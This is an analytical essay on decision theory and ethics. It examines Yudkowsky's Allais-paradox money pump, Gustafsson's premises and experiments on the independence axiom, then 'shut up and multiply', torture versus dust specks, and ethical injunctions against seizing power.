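A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves her worse off for certain. In Yudkowsky's version, the operator rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends with no prize if the result is above 34. Otherwise, the prize depends on how a switch is set at 12:05. If it is at A, the player gets $24,000. If it is at B, she gets a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The player has the common preferences and will pay a penny to act on each of them. The switch starts at A.

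1. Before noon, setting A gives her a 34% chance of $24,000 and setting B a 33% chance of $27,000. She prefers the second and pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. At noon the die comes up 12, so the game continues.
3. Setting A would now give her $24,000 for certain, while setting B gives her a 33/34 chance of $27,000. She prefers the certain money and pays another penny to move the switch back.
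4. At 12:05 she collects $24,000.

If she had never touched the switch, she would have had the $24,000 and both pennies. If the die had come up above 34, she would have won nothing wherever the switch was set, and lost one penny. Either way she ends up poorer than if she had done nothing, and Yudkowsky concluded that "there is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way".

Some readers objected that the gambles were one-off offers, and that people would go by the average payout if they could play thousands of times. This objection does not address the scheme, which takes the player's money in a single game. Nor does the scheme assume that players should go by the average payout, since a player who was cautious in both choices would leave the switch at A throughout and lose nothing.

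### Foresight and sticking to a plan

A player who knows the whole schedule can avoid losing her pennies. Before noon, she works out that at 12:01 she will want the certain $24,000. If she pays to move the switch to B now, she will pay again to move it back. Leaving it at A gives her the same chance of the same prize for free, so she refuses the first trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that foresight defeats the simplest kind of pump. He adds that a pump must work on someone who knows what is coming, because losing money to a better-informed opponent does not show irrationality.

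But he also describes a scheme that works on a player with foresight. In a version with Yudkowsky's gambles, the switch starts at B, and she can move it to A for free after the noon roll. Before noon, the operator offers to lock the switch at B for a penny. She foresees that if she refuses and the game continues, she will move the switch to A. Refusing therefore amounts to a 34% chance of $24,000, while accepting gives her a 33% chance of $27,000, less a penny. She prefers the second, so she pays, even though she could have had the same chance of $27,000 for free by refusing the lock and leaving the switch at B.

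Allais's original gambles need a longer scheme, which Gustafsson builds around a coin toss. Suppose, using Savage's sums, that a woman will hold Gamble 3 if the coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss she would pay a penny to exchange Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1. Before the toss, her prospects are the same with or without these exchanges: a 5% chance of $2,500,000, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. The penny therefore does not improve her odds. If she foresees this, she will pay half a penny in advance to stop herself from trading, although she could have kept her original prospects without paying anything.

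The remaining way to avoid the sure loss is to make a plan and keep to it. In the game with the lock, the player decides before noon to leave the switch at B, refuses the lock, and doesn't move the switch after the roll. She gets the chance she wanted and pays nothing. But at 12:01 she turns down a certain $24,000, which she would then prefer, because of her earlier decision.

To rule this out, the argument needs a premise about choice over time, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. It holds that whether an option is rational at a given moment depends only on what can still happen. Once the die has come up 12, the 66 results that would have ended the game can no longer happen. Separability therefore requires the player to choose as if she were facing the choice between the certain $24,000 and the gamble for the first time.

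Gustafsson defends the premise by examining how the player could keep to a plan. If she still prefers the certain money, all things considered, then leaving the switch alone means acting against her preference, which he regards as irrational. If making the plan changes what she prefers, she avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes. If the plan makes her unable to move the switch, she has an option that the original game did not include, and the operator could charge for it. She might instead value keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson sees no reason for her to do so once her grounds for making the plan have lapsed, and he compares this to caring about a sunk cost.

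The economist Mark Machina rejected premises of this kind in 1989. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, reasonably, because he has had his chance. Her reason depends on an outcome that was possible before the toss and no longer is. A defender of separability can answer that the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome, so that "daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "daughter gets the treat". This answer works well for the mother but is harder to extend to the player at the switch, unless the player also cares about something other than money.

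Gustafsson's argument also assumes that if a set of preferences would force a person into irrationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational in every situation. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever exploit her preferences can reject this premise and say that the weakness does her no harm. The two pennies the player pays in Yudkowsky's example are best understood as a sign of a conflict between what she wants before noon and what she wants afterwards. Whether that conflict is irrational depends on separability, which Yudkowsky assumes in his essay without stating it.

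### Buchak's case for caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give more weight to a gamble's worst outcomes than expected-utility theory allows. Her reason is that someone who gambles once gets one of the outcomes, not the average of them. This extra weight is separate from how much the person values different amounts of money, which their utilities already measure.

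Her formula starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use the square of the probability instead. In Savage's gambles, let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1 and $2,500,000 be worth 2. The four gambles then score:

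- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did at lunch. With the same utilities, Gamble 2 has an ordinary expected utility of 1.09, compared with 1 for Gamble 1. Squaring the probabilities would not produce the common choices in Yudkowsky's version, because it lowers the value of the second option relative to the first by the same factor in both pairs. Using the average of the probability and its square does produce them, for suitable utilities.

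The formula gives Allais's prudent person a definite rule, which answers the complaint that she is merely confused. But it does not protect her from Gustafsson's schemes; she still has to pay for the lock or leave the switch alone when she would rather move it. Buchak's defenders must therefore reject one of Gustafsson's premises, most naturally separability, because they hold that the parts of a gamble must be evaluated together.

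The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem in 2017. Someone who wins $500,000 could still go on to have a good or bad life, so the prize is not a final outcome. When they replaced each prize with a range of possible values, the squared weighting no longer recommended Allais's choices. Buchak's rule may depend on treating a gamble as more separate from the rest of life than it is.

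### Do people endorse independence on reflection?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test that avoids these premises. According to Dietrich and colleagues, he calls a way of choosing rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone has explained the analysis to her. Savage's first answers were irrational for him by that test. Researchers have tried to find out whether he was typical.

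In 1952 Allais gave a questionnaire to people he considered capable of rational choice, including decision theorists and his own students. When he published some of the results in 1979, he reported that 46% had violated expected utility on his best-known gambles. In 1968 the management researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people written arguments for and against the expected-utility axioms, then interviewed them. They moved towards the axioms during the interviews, but he may have persuaded them while meaning only to check that they understood.

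Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky removed the interview in 1974. They let people choose, showed them arguments, and let them choose again. Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 participants made Allais's choices at the end. They also asked a different group to rate the arguments before choosing. That group tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both come from small groups making hypothetical choices. A later replication used 147 participants and real payments. About 41% violated the axiom before reading an argument against their choices, and about the same share did so afterwards. In the final round, 50 people made Allais's choices and 11 violated the axiom in the opposite direction.

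In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained a result closer to Savage's experience. They asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, offering independence and other axioms along with control rules that were their opposites. Participants then chose between gambles. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had selected, the researchers pointed this out and let them change either, both or neither. Participants had selected 85% of the axioms and only 10% of the control rules. When they resolved a conflict with an axiom, they changed their choice of gamble 79% of the time and dropped the axiom otherwise. For control rules, they changed their choice of gamble only 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes.

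Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They traced the difference to two of the six axioms: transitivity, and a rule that adding an option should not change a person's preference between the others. They found no such effect for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run a larger online experiment on independence alone, in which 75% of people selected the axiom and 25% selected its opposite. Participants revised choices that conflicted with the axiom 31% of the time, and revised choices that conflicted with its opposite at the same rate.

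Most people like independence when it is stated as a general rule, but there is little evidence that they treat their own violations as errors to correct. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise the violations, because independence involves gambles within gambles and is harder to follow than transitivity. This would help Savage's side, since people cannot reject an argument they have not understood. But Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's classic problems with people of widely varying numerical skill and found that the paradoxes became more common as skill increased, so weakness with numbers is not a good general explanation of the pattern.

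### How much depends on the design

Yudkowsky wrote that a majority of subjects make both of the conflicting choices. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiment of 1979, 61% did. Mongin reports that most other early experiments found violations in 27% to 42% of people, and that Kahneman and Tversky had calibrated their numbers skilfully. Violations are more common with gambles built like Yudkowsky's, which scale both probabilities down by the same factor, than with gambles built like Savage's.

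In 2021, the economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies of the Savage type. In the abstract, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, they call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present the gambles as lists of probabilities. It tends to reverse when the risky gambles divide the probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. Allais's own example offered huge hypothetical prizes and listed their probabilities, so it met two of the conditions that favour the paradox.

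*The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (Weber 2007) used smaller sums. For gambles with a middle prize of $250, 36% of the students showed Allais's pattern, 15% showed the reverse and 48% made choices consistent with expected utility. Weber then tested the effect of splitting outcomes, for example by describing an 11% chance of a prize as a 10% chance and a 1% chance of the same prize. Splitting does not change the possible prizes or their probabilities, but it eliminated the paradox, even when it did not make the shared part of the two gambles easier to see.

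This is awkward for anyone who defends the common choices as a considered attitude to risk. Allais's prudent person and Buchak's cautious one both care about the odds, and splitting the same odds across two lines doesn't change them. If the preference disappears after the split, then for many people it was probably a reaction to the wording. That is better evidence of error than Yudkowsky's example of losing pennies, because it requires no assumption about choice over time.

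Weber's result also complicates Savage's example. Savage's table of tickets splits the outcomes, listing ticket 1 separately from tickets 2 to 11 even where they pay the same prize. The result suggests that such a layout can change people's choices whether or not they follow his argument. Savage gave his reasons, so he was presumably not just responding to the layout. But when other people look at his table and change their minds, an experimenter would have to test the argument and the layout separately to know which one caused the change.

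## How "shut up and multiply" was argued for

Yudkowsky's Allais gambles were about money. Later that month, in *Circular Altruism* (22 January 2008), he applied the same reasoning to human lives. He wrote that calculating may feel cold-blooded, but he thought this discomfort counted for almost nothing when someone could die. He advised readers to "shut up and multiply", which means multiplying the number of lives an option could save by the probability of saving them, and acting on the result.

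He had begun building the argument the year before with *Scope Insensitivity*, which appeared on 14 May 2007 and used the example of drowning birds. Four days later, *One Life Against the World* added the moral claim that two lives are worth twice as much as one. On 30 October, *Torture vs. Dust Specks* asked readers to weigh one terrible harm against a vast number of tiny ones. He argued for an answer in *Circular Altruism* in January 2008 and defended his argument later that month in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*.

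The slogan sounds like "shut up and calculate", the physicist David Mermin's 1989 summary of the view that physicists should use the equations of quantum mechanics without asking what they mean. The resemblance is probably deliberate, though Yudkowsky does not mention the physics phrase in either of the 2008 essays. In the comments, one reader misquoted him as writing "shut up and calculate".

The community later softened the advice. An early LessWrong wiki page, *Shut up and multiply*, describes trusting the mathematics even when it feels wrong as a key rationalist skill. The version last updated in 2021, *Shut Up and Multiply*, limits this to cases where people can tell that their intuitions have probably gone wrong and the calculation has not. It advises anyone unsure to do the calculation and then go with their gut until they have more experience.

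### Saving 400 people or gambling on 500

Yudkowsky considered a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 people on average. He wrote that most people choose the certain 400, which he called foolish. He then described the same options in terms of deaths, so that either 100 people die for certain or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. He wrote that a majority choose the gamble when the options are described this way.

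He cited no experiment for these majorities, but Tversky and Kahneman had found a reversal of this kind in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, only 22% did. Both programmes saved 200 people on average, so multiplying would not have favoured either. In Yudkowsky's version, multiplying favours the gamble, and fewer people might switch when the wording changes.

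Someone who does switch is inconsistent, whatever value she places on lives. If she takes the certain rescue under the first description, then

U(400 saved) > 0.9 × U(500 saved) + 0.1 × U(none saved)

If she takes the gamble under the second description, the inequality must be reversed. No utility function allows both choices, because utilities are assigned to outcomes, and the outcomes are the same under both descriptions. One reader noticed that this assumes exactly 500 people are in danger, which the first description leaves open. Another suggested that people want to be heroes for certain under the first description and to avoid being villains for certain under the second. That would make their choices consistent, but only if they were choosing partly for their own sake, which is what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

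Someone who takes the certain 400 under both descriptions is not inconsistent at all. Suppose her utility for saving n people is

u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/200)

Each additional life saved adds value for her, but less than the one before. The certain rescue is worth 0.865 to her and the gamble 0.9 × 0.918 = 0.826, so she saves the 400. She would gamble only if the chance of saving all 500 were above about 94%, whereas someone who counts every life equally would gamble above 80%. Her preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

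Yudkowsky rules her out by remarking in parentheses that lives saved "don't diminish in marginal utility", which is a moral premise. The slogan covers multiplying by both the probability and the number of lives, but expected-utility theory justifies only multiplying by the probability. Multiplying by the number of lives requires the further claim that each life counts the same however many others the rescuer saves.

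### The case for counting every life equally

In *One Life Against the World*, Yudkowsky imagines pulling one of two deaf children off a railway track and then stopping to sip a Diet Pepsi, because he has already saved a life of unimaginable value and has no further motive to act. This is plainly monstrous, and he concludes that there is a duty to save as many lives as possible instead of stopping at a number that seems good enough.

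The example shows that the second child matters, but not that she matters exactly as much as the first. With the exponential function above, saving the second child is worth 99.5% as much as saving the first, so the cautious rescuer would go back for her too. Many practical choices don't depend on exact proportionality either. In *Feeling Moral*, the version of *Circular Altruism* in the collected Sequences, Yudkowsky compares a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with spending the money on mosquito nets that would save some 200 children. Anyone who thinks it is better to save 200 children than one patient should buy the nets, even if she doesn't think it is exactly 200 times better.

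He makes a better argument in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He writes that the value of saving a life does not depend on how many people are already alive on the other side of the planet, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. If that is right, the utility function is linear in the number of lives saved, and the rescuer should gamble.

Stated like that, the argument nearly assumes its conclusion. A weaker, more neutral requirement is that she make the same choices however many people are safe elsewhere. The exponential function also meets this requirement, as the linear one does, because adding a fixed number of survivors to every outcome only rescales her utilities.

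But the exponential function looks much worse over many rescues. Suppose that 100 separate groups of 500 people are in the same danger, and she makes one decision for all of them. Gambling for every group saves 45,000 people on average instead of 40,000, and the chance of saving fewer than 40,000 is less than one in a thousand. She would still refuse, because her function gives enormous weight to the remote possibility that more than half of the gambles fail. Some other curved functions would let her refuse one gamble and accept a hundred, but then her choice for one group would depend on how many people were safe elsewhere. Her caution is therefore coherent but hard to defend as a policy for saving people.

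Another argument for the gamble, which Yudkowsky did not use, is that all 500 people should want the rescuer to take it if nobody knows which 100 the certain option would abandon. Each person then has an 80% chance of surviving under the certain option and a 90% chance under the gamble. The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general result in 1955. If each person in a group satisfies the axioms, whoever chooses on their behalf does too, and she is indifferent whenever all of them are, then her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. These arguments give a much firmer basis for adding up lives than the example of the children on the track does.

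People no longer all agree on the gamble when they know who would be left behind. One reader recast the example as the last lifeboat on the Titanic, which can leave safely with 40 people aboard or take another ten and run a one-in-ten risk of sinking with everyone. Taking them saves 45 people on average instead of 40. The reader found this a more convincing case for the gamble than the original, but taking the extra ten would lower the other 40's chance of survival from 100% to 90%, and some of them might object. Other readers imagined that the 500 were the last people on Earth. Losing all of them would then also end humanity, so even someone who counts every life equally might prefer to save 400 for certain.

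### Torture or dust specks

*Torture vs. Dust Specks* presents a choice between one person being horribly tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye that irritates it for a fraction of a second. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. Yudkowsky clarified in the comments that the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes.

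Yudkowsky at first wrote only that he thought the answer was obvious. Robin Hanson replied that it was obviously torture, and Yudkowsky agreed, attributing the appeal of the specks mainly to scope insensitivity. A day after posing the question, he published *A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*, in which he told readers who had avoided choosing to choose despite their discomfort.

Scope insensitivity might explain why people prefer the specks, but it does not prove them wrong. *Circular Altruism* uses a series of small steps to argue that they are wrong, much as a reader had done in the comments. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.

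1. Torturing a googol people for one second less than fifty years is worse than torturing one person for the full fifty.
2. Torturing a googol times as many people again, for very slightly less time, is worse still.
3. Continuing in this way, with a slightly milder harm and a googol times as many victims at each step, eventually leads to a googolplex people with one dust speck each.
4. So a googolplex dust specks are worse than one person's torture.

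A googolplex is large enough for the steps to be small. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, and removing them one at a time requires a number of victims with about 160 billion digits. A googolplex has a googol digits, so almost all the steps remain for gradually reducing a second of torture to a speck.

Someone who accepts every step and still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get the driver anywhere. Such preferences violate transitivity, so this argument more plausibly rests on coherence than the one about the 400 lives does.

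The chain argument still needs moral judgements, because the axioms do not mention numbers of victims. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reduces it to two premises: that replacing a harm with a slightly milder one that affects vastly more people is worse, and that "worse than" is transitive. He also names philosophers who accept the conclusion without being utilitarians. Karnofsky's dialogue *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* also proceeds in gradual steps, but starts from benefits. He asks the reader to compare a relaxing day at the beach for one person with a few hours at the beach for another.

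In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky leaves out the chain and claims more than the theory supports. He replaces the specks with hiccups and the torture with being torn apart by sharks. If hiccups have any negative value, he writes, then "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence" some number of them must be as bad as the shark attack. This is a mistake. Let a shark attack have a badness of 5, and let S hiccups have a badness of

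S / (S + 1 trillion)

Every extra hiccup makes matters worse, but the total badness never reaches 1, no matter how many hiccups there are. Utilities like these satisfy all four axioms. In 2007, a reader had proposed a function of the same type for specks.

The chain does show that such a limit has an awkward consequence. If no number of specks is as bad as one torture, then somewhere between a speck and fifty years of torture there must be two almost identical harms such that inflicting the milder one on a googol times as many people is no worse. One reader suggested ranking people from the worst off to the best off and giving the nth person's suffering a weight of 1/n². These weights never add up to more than about 1.64, so no number of specks can outweigh the torture. But under the same rule, torturing two people is only 1.25 times as bad as torturing one, and torturing a million is less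 than twice as bad. Yudkowsky had replied to such suggestions that a curve that shrinks 3^^^3 to a small constant would have to be practically flat.

### Harms too small or too different to add

Many readers thought a speck was too trivial to count. One gave the example of taking a millilitre of water a day from each of 100,000 people, which does no harm, instead of ten litres a day from one person, who would die. Another answered that expected-utility reasoning adds up harm, not water, so if nobody is worse off for losing a millilitre, the total harm is zero and the reasoning gives the right answer. Yudkowsky had introduced the speck as the least bad thing that can happen to someone, and one commenter replied that anyone who rounds it down to zero should substitute something slightly worse. This seems right, since a reader who replaces the speck with a stubbed toe will find the conclusion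 about as shocking.

Others held that torture and specks differ in kind, so that no number of specks can match torture. A commenter on *The Empty White Room*, a post about rankings of this type, gave each outcome two numbers and compared the second numbers only when the first were equal. Saving a friend's life is then (1, 0), which beats (0, 3^^^3) worth of comfortable seat cushions. The obvious difficulty is where to draw the line. In *Torture and Dust Specks and Joy Oh My*, a defender replies that nobody can say exactly when grains of sand become a heap, yet heaps exist. But little depends on whether a borderline pile is called a heap. If no number of harms below the line can outweigh one above it, a tiny difference in pain would matter more than any number of victims.

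Yudkowsky's main reply was that if one value had strict priority, the others would never affect a decision. Almost anything a person does slightly changes someone's chance of torture or death, so the higher value would always decide. He credited the point to the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who had made it about the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. If their First Law, never to harm a human being or let one come to harm, had strict priority, their other two laws would never affect what they did. Similarly, someone who gave preventing torture strict priority would never bother to blink away a speck, because she could spend the effort on something with a tiny chance of saving a victim.

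Yudkowsky noted that people insist no amount of money is worth a life, yet accept a small risk of death by driving an extra mile to save $10. He thought they talk in absolutes partly because a rule with exceptions sounds easy to abuse, and partly because refusing to bargain makes a person seem trustworthy. These may be good reasons to announce a rule, but they do not show that the speaker really holds values that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

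This is a strong argument against strict priority, which violates the continuity axiom. It does not work against someone who only limits how bad specks can be in total. If she uses the function above, with torture at 5 and specks in place of hiccups, one speck is about a trillionth of a unit bad. She would accept a one-in-ten-trillion chance of somebody being tortured to prevent one certain speck. Specks therefore affect her choices, but she still counts 3^^^3 of them as less bad than the torture. Yudkowsky's only argument against her is the chain, with its moral premise.

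Two philosophers offer ways to resist the chain by giving up a different axiom. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* describes the work of Larry Temkin, who uses sequences of this kind to argue that "better than" is not always transitive. The number of victims might decide each comparison between neighbours in the chain, while severity decides the comparison between its two ends. Ruth Chang argues instead that some options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, which conflicts with completeness. Temkin's answer has a serious drawback, since it leaves a person open to the simplest money pumps. Chang's is easier to accept, because completeness was already doubtful, but it does not explain how a person should choose between two options on a par when she has to pick one.

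### Fairness to the one person

Another group of readers objected to making one person suffer for the convenience of others. One commenter on *Revisiting torture vs dust specks* insisted on "counting people one at a time". He argued that anyone ought to accept a speck to save a stranger from fifty years of torture. He would not act on behalf of those who refused, because he had too little sympathy for them. Others imagined a poll of all 3^^^3 people and expected them to vote for the specks.

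A reader answered by asking what would follow if each of a googolplex people were willing to be tortured for 25 years to spare one person fifty. Their willingness would not make it better to torture all of them than to torture the one person, so willingness to make a sacrifice is not enough to show that everyone should make it together. Actual consent might matter more, because volunteers have no complaint against the person who accepts their offer, but nobody in the puzzle has volunteered.

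A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog objects that adding up harms across separate minds creates "phantom suffering", since nobody feels the sum of a trillion specks. That is true, but nobody feels the sum of a million tortures either, and a million tortures are still far worse than one. The same commenter proposes choosing from behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing which person one will be. In a world of a trillion people, this means choosing between a certain speck and a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture. American drivers, often for trivial reasons, take a risk of a fatal crash about ten thousand times as high with every mile they travel. Choosing this way may therefore support Yudkowsky's answer, and more clearly so with 3^^^3 people, because each person's chance of torture is then incomparably smaller.

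A commenter on a rerun of *Torture vs. Dust Specks* gave a clever reply to the fairness objection. Suppose five people are suffering 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of pain. Adding one unit to each leaves them with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding five units to the first person alone leaves them with 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two results differ only in who suffers which amount. Likewise, with a trillion people at a trillion levels of pain, giving everyone a speck produces the same amounts of pain as torturing one person. Someone who is impartial between people must therefore call the two equally bad, even if she cares a great deal about equality.

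The argument requires a single scale of equal steps from a speck to torture, with somebody already suffering at every level except the top. Readers who think torture is different in kind will deny that there is such a scale. But if a reader objects only to the unequal distribution of pain, that objection doesn't apply, at least in a population like this one, because the distribution is the same whichever option is chosen.

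### Which utilitarian claims Yudkowsky accepted

Paul Gowder, a reader, charged Yudkowsky with relying on utilitarian intuitions that he had not defended. Yudkowsky agreed that he relied on intuitions, because "there is nothing else to argue from". In his view, moral reasoning begins with judgements about particular cases and corrects them using more general judgements, such as the judgement that preferences should not be circular. He held that someone who threw out all her intuitions would have no more morality than a rock. This position is more modest than the one he took when he attacked Allais's defenders for trusting their feelings about a gamble. It makes the dispute about specks a conflict between intuitions, and he thinks we should usually follow the more reflective ones.

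He also complained that Gowder had not explained what he meant by utilitarianism, and listed seven claims that the word might cover:

| Claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences alone determine which actions are right | Unsure about the wording |
| 2. Actions deserve praise if good consequences were a justified expectation | True, he guesses, but people should not worry about praise |
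| 3. Outcomes count in proportion to their probability | Accepts |
| 4. Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function | Does not accept |
| 5. Two harms are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6. The same harm to two people, independently, is exactly twice as bad as to one | Accepts |
| 7. A small enough chance of a much worse harm is preferable to a certain lesser harm | Accepts |

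Claims 3 and 7 belong to expected-utility theory, and claim 7 is close to a restatement of continuity. Someone can accept both and still save the 400 or choose the specks. Claim 5 is an ethical claim that almost everyone would accept. Claim 6 turns expected utility into adding up lives and harms, and accepting it settles both of Yudkowsky's puzzles.

His rejection of claim 4 is surprising in someone who took expected utility as the standard for decisions, and he did not explain it in the essay. He called himself a utilitarian, but wrote that what makes a single event valuable may be complicated. For example, he would rather people composed music than machines without feelings, so that someone has the joy of composing it. He wanted to keep things simple only when multiplying that value by quantities and probabilities. He also did not treat every life as interchangeable. In a 2014 conversation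 about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said that creating a new life is worth less than saving an existing one, though he put the two within a factor of ten of each other.

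## Why humans were told to keep rules and machines were not

In October 2008, nine months after telling readers to "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky argued that a person should not murder, steal or cheat her way to power, even if she calculates that everyone will be better off. His reason concerned the human brain, and he did not think it applied to a well-designed AI.

### Corrupted hardware

*Ethical injunction*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, summarises the conjecture about evolution that the argument starts from. Corrupt behaviour helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but people who seemed corrupt found it hard to get power. The surest way to seem honest is to believe that one is. Evolution would therefore have favoured rebels who meant to rule for the good of the tribe but served their own interests once in charge.

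In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky asks what someone should do if she knows she has such a brain, which he calls "corrupted hardware". If seizing power seems to her best for the tribe, that may be very weak evidence that it is, because it would probably seem that way whether or not it was.

Suppose that seizing power would help the tribe in one case out of a hundred. A fair judge recognises 90% of the good cases and mistakes 5% of the bad ones for good. When she concludes that a seizure would help, she is right about 15% of the time. A self-serving judge is equally good at recognising the good cases, but mistakes half of the bad ones for good. When she concludes that a seizure would help, she is right less than 2% of the time, which is barely above the 1% she started with.

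Yudkowsky's remedy is a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. He avoids the milder wording "even when it seems to be for the good of the tribe" because a person who wants power will reply that in her case it really is. He treats murder the same way. He calls these rules consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up", because people who follow them produce better results than people who judge each case on its merits. He does not think the rules are right in themselves. Creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule, since they might otherwise refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

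One reader suspected that Yudkowsky was backing away from his own slogan. Multiplying seems to favour killing 10,000 people for a 10% chance of saving a million, because that saves 100,000 on average. Another reader answered by pointing to Stalin and Mao. This historical argument defends the rule better than the evolutionary story, which is hard to test. If people who kill for the greater good have usually been wrong about it, the rule is sensible whatever caused their mistakes. Yudkowsky appeals to "historical statistics" of this kind but does not give any.

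### Why not correct the sum?

In *Ethical Injunctions*, published about a week later, Yudkowsky considers the obvious reply that a person who knows about her bias can allow for it, and rob the bank if the corrected calculation still favours robbery. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems right after thought.

Suppose a woman believes that stealing from a bank to fund a charity would save 200 lives if her plan is sound. If the plan has a serious flaw, it would do as much harm as 5,000 deaths, by discrediting every charity like hers. If she puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, the theft has an expected value of

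0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −320 lives

If she puts it at 1%, the answer is

0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 5,000 = +148 lives

The decision depends on whether the chance of a flaw is above or below about 4%, and the person who wants the money is the one estimating that chance. Yudkowsky asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He also noticed that people who reconsidered their ethics in light of such arguments always wanted looser rules, though honest mistakes would presumably go both ways.

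His other reason for injunctions is that some actions are "black-swan bets", which usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person did not consider. Self-deception is his main example. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor. People had also urged him to lie about the Singularity, the expected arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to win more support. He replied that they had no idea of the risks, since a liar must protect the lie from every truth that might expose it.

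Yudkowsky did not treat injunctions as absolute. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman had found them aboard and let them stay because he believed they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid decided not to warn him, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not say a word against what Haukelid did. But a person can recognise a genuine exception only by using the judgement that the rule tells her to distrust. His partial answer is that she should ask whether she is wiser than her ethics before she is tempted.

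Another weakness, which a reader of the essay pointed out, is that people often break a rule by persuading themselves that it does not apply. An injunction against stealing can stop someone from recalculating whether to steal, but they can still reconsider what counts as stealing. Shoplifters, for instance, may argue that the shop never rightfully owned its goods because it got them by exploiting workers.

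Injunctions are also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's treatment of the Allais gambles. In his scheme for taking pennies from the player, he assumed that she should judge each choice afresh, whatever she had planned earlier. An injunction requires her to keep to an earlier decision against her present judgement. The two positions are compatible if her later judgement is less reliable than her earlier one, as it may be when she stands to gain power, but nothing about the two-penny switch makes her judgement less reliable after noon.

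### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can also fail when the person doing it has no selfish motive. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

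Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is then one in a million, which makes the risk about a thousand times the published figure. Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

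If a second, independent argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk falls to about two in a billion.

The blogger Scott Alexander brought the same idea to LessWrong in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and the incumbent would then have a 50% chance, the overall chance of winning is only about 99.5%.

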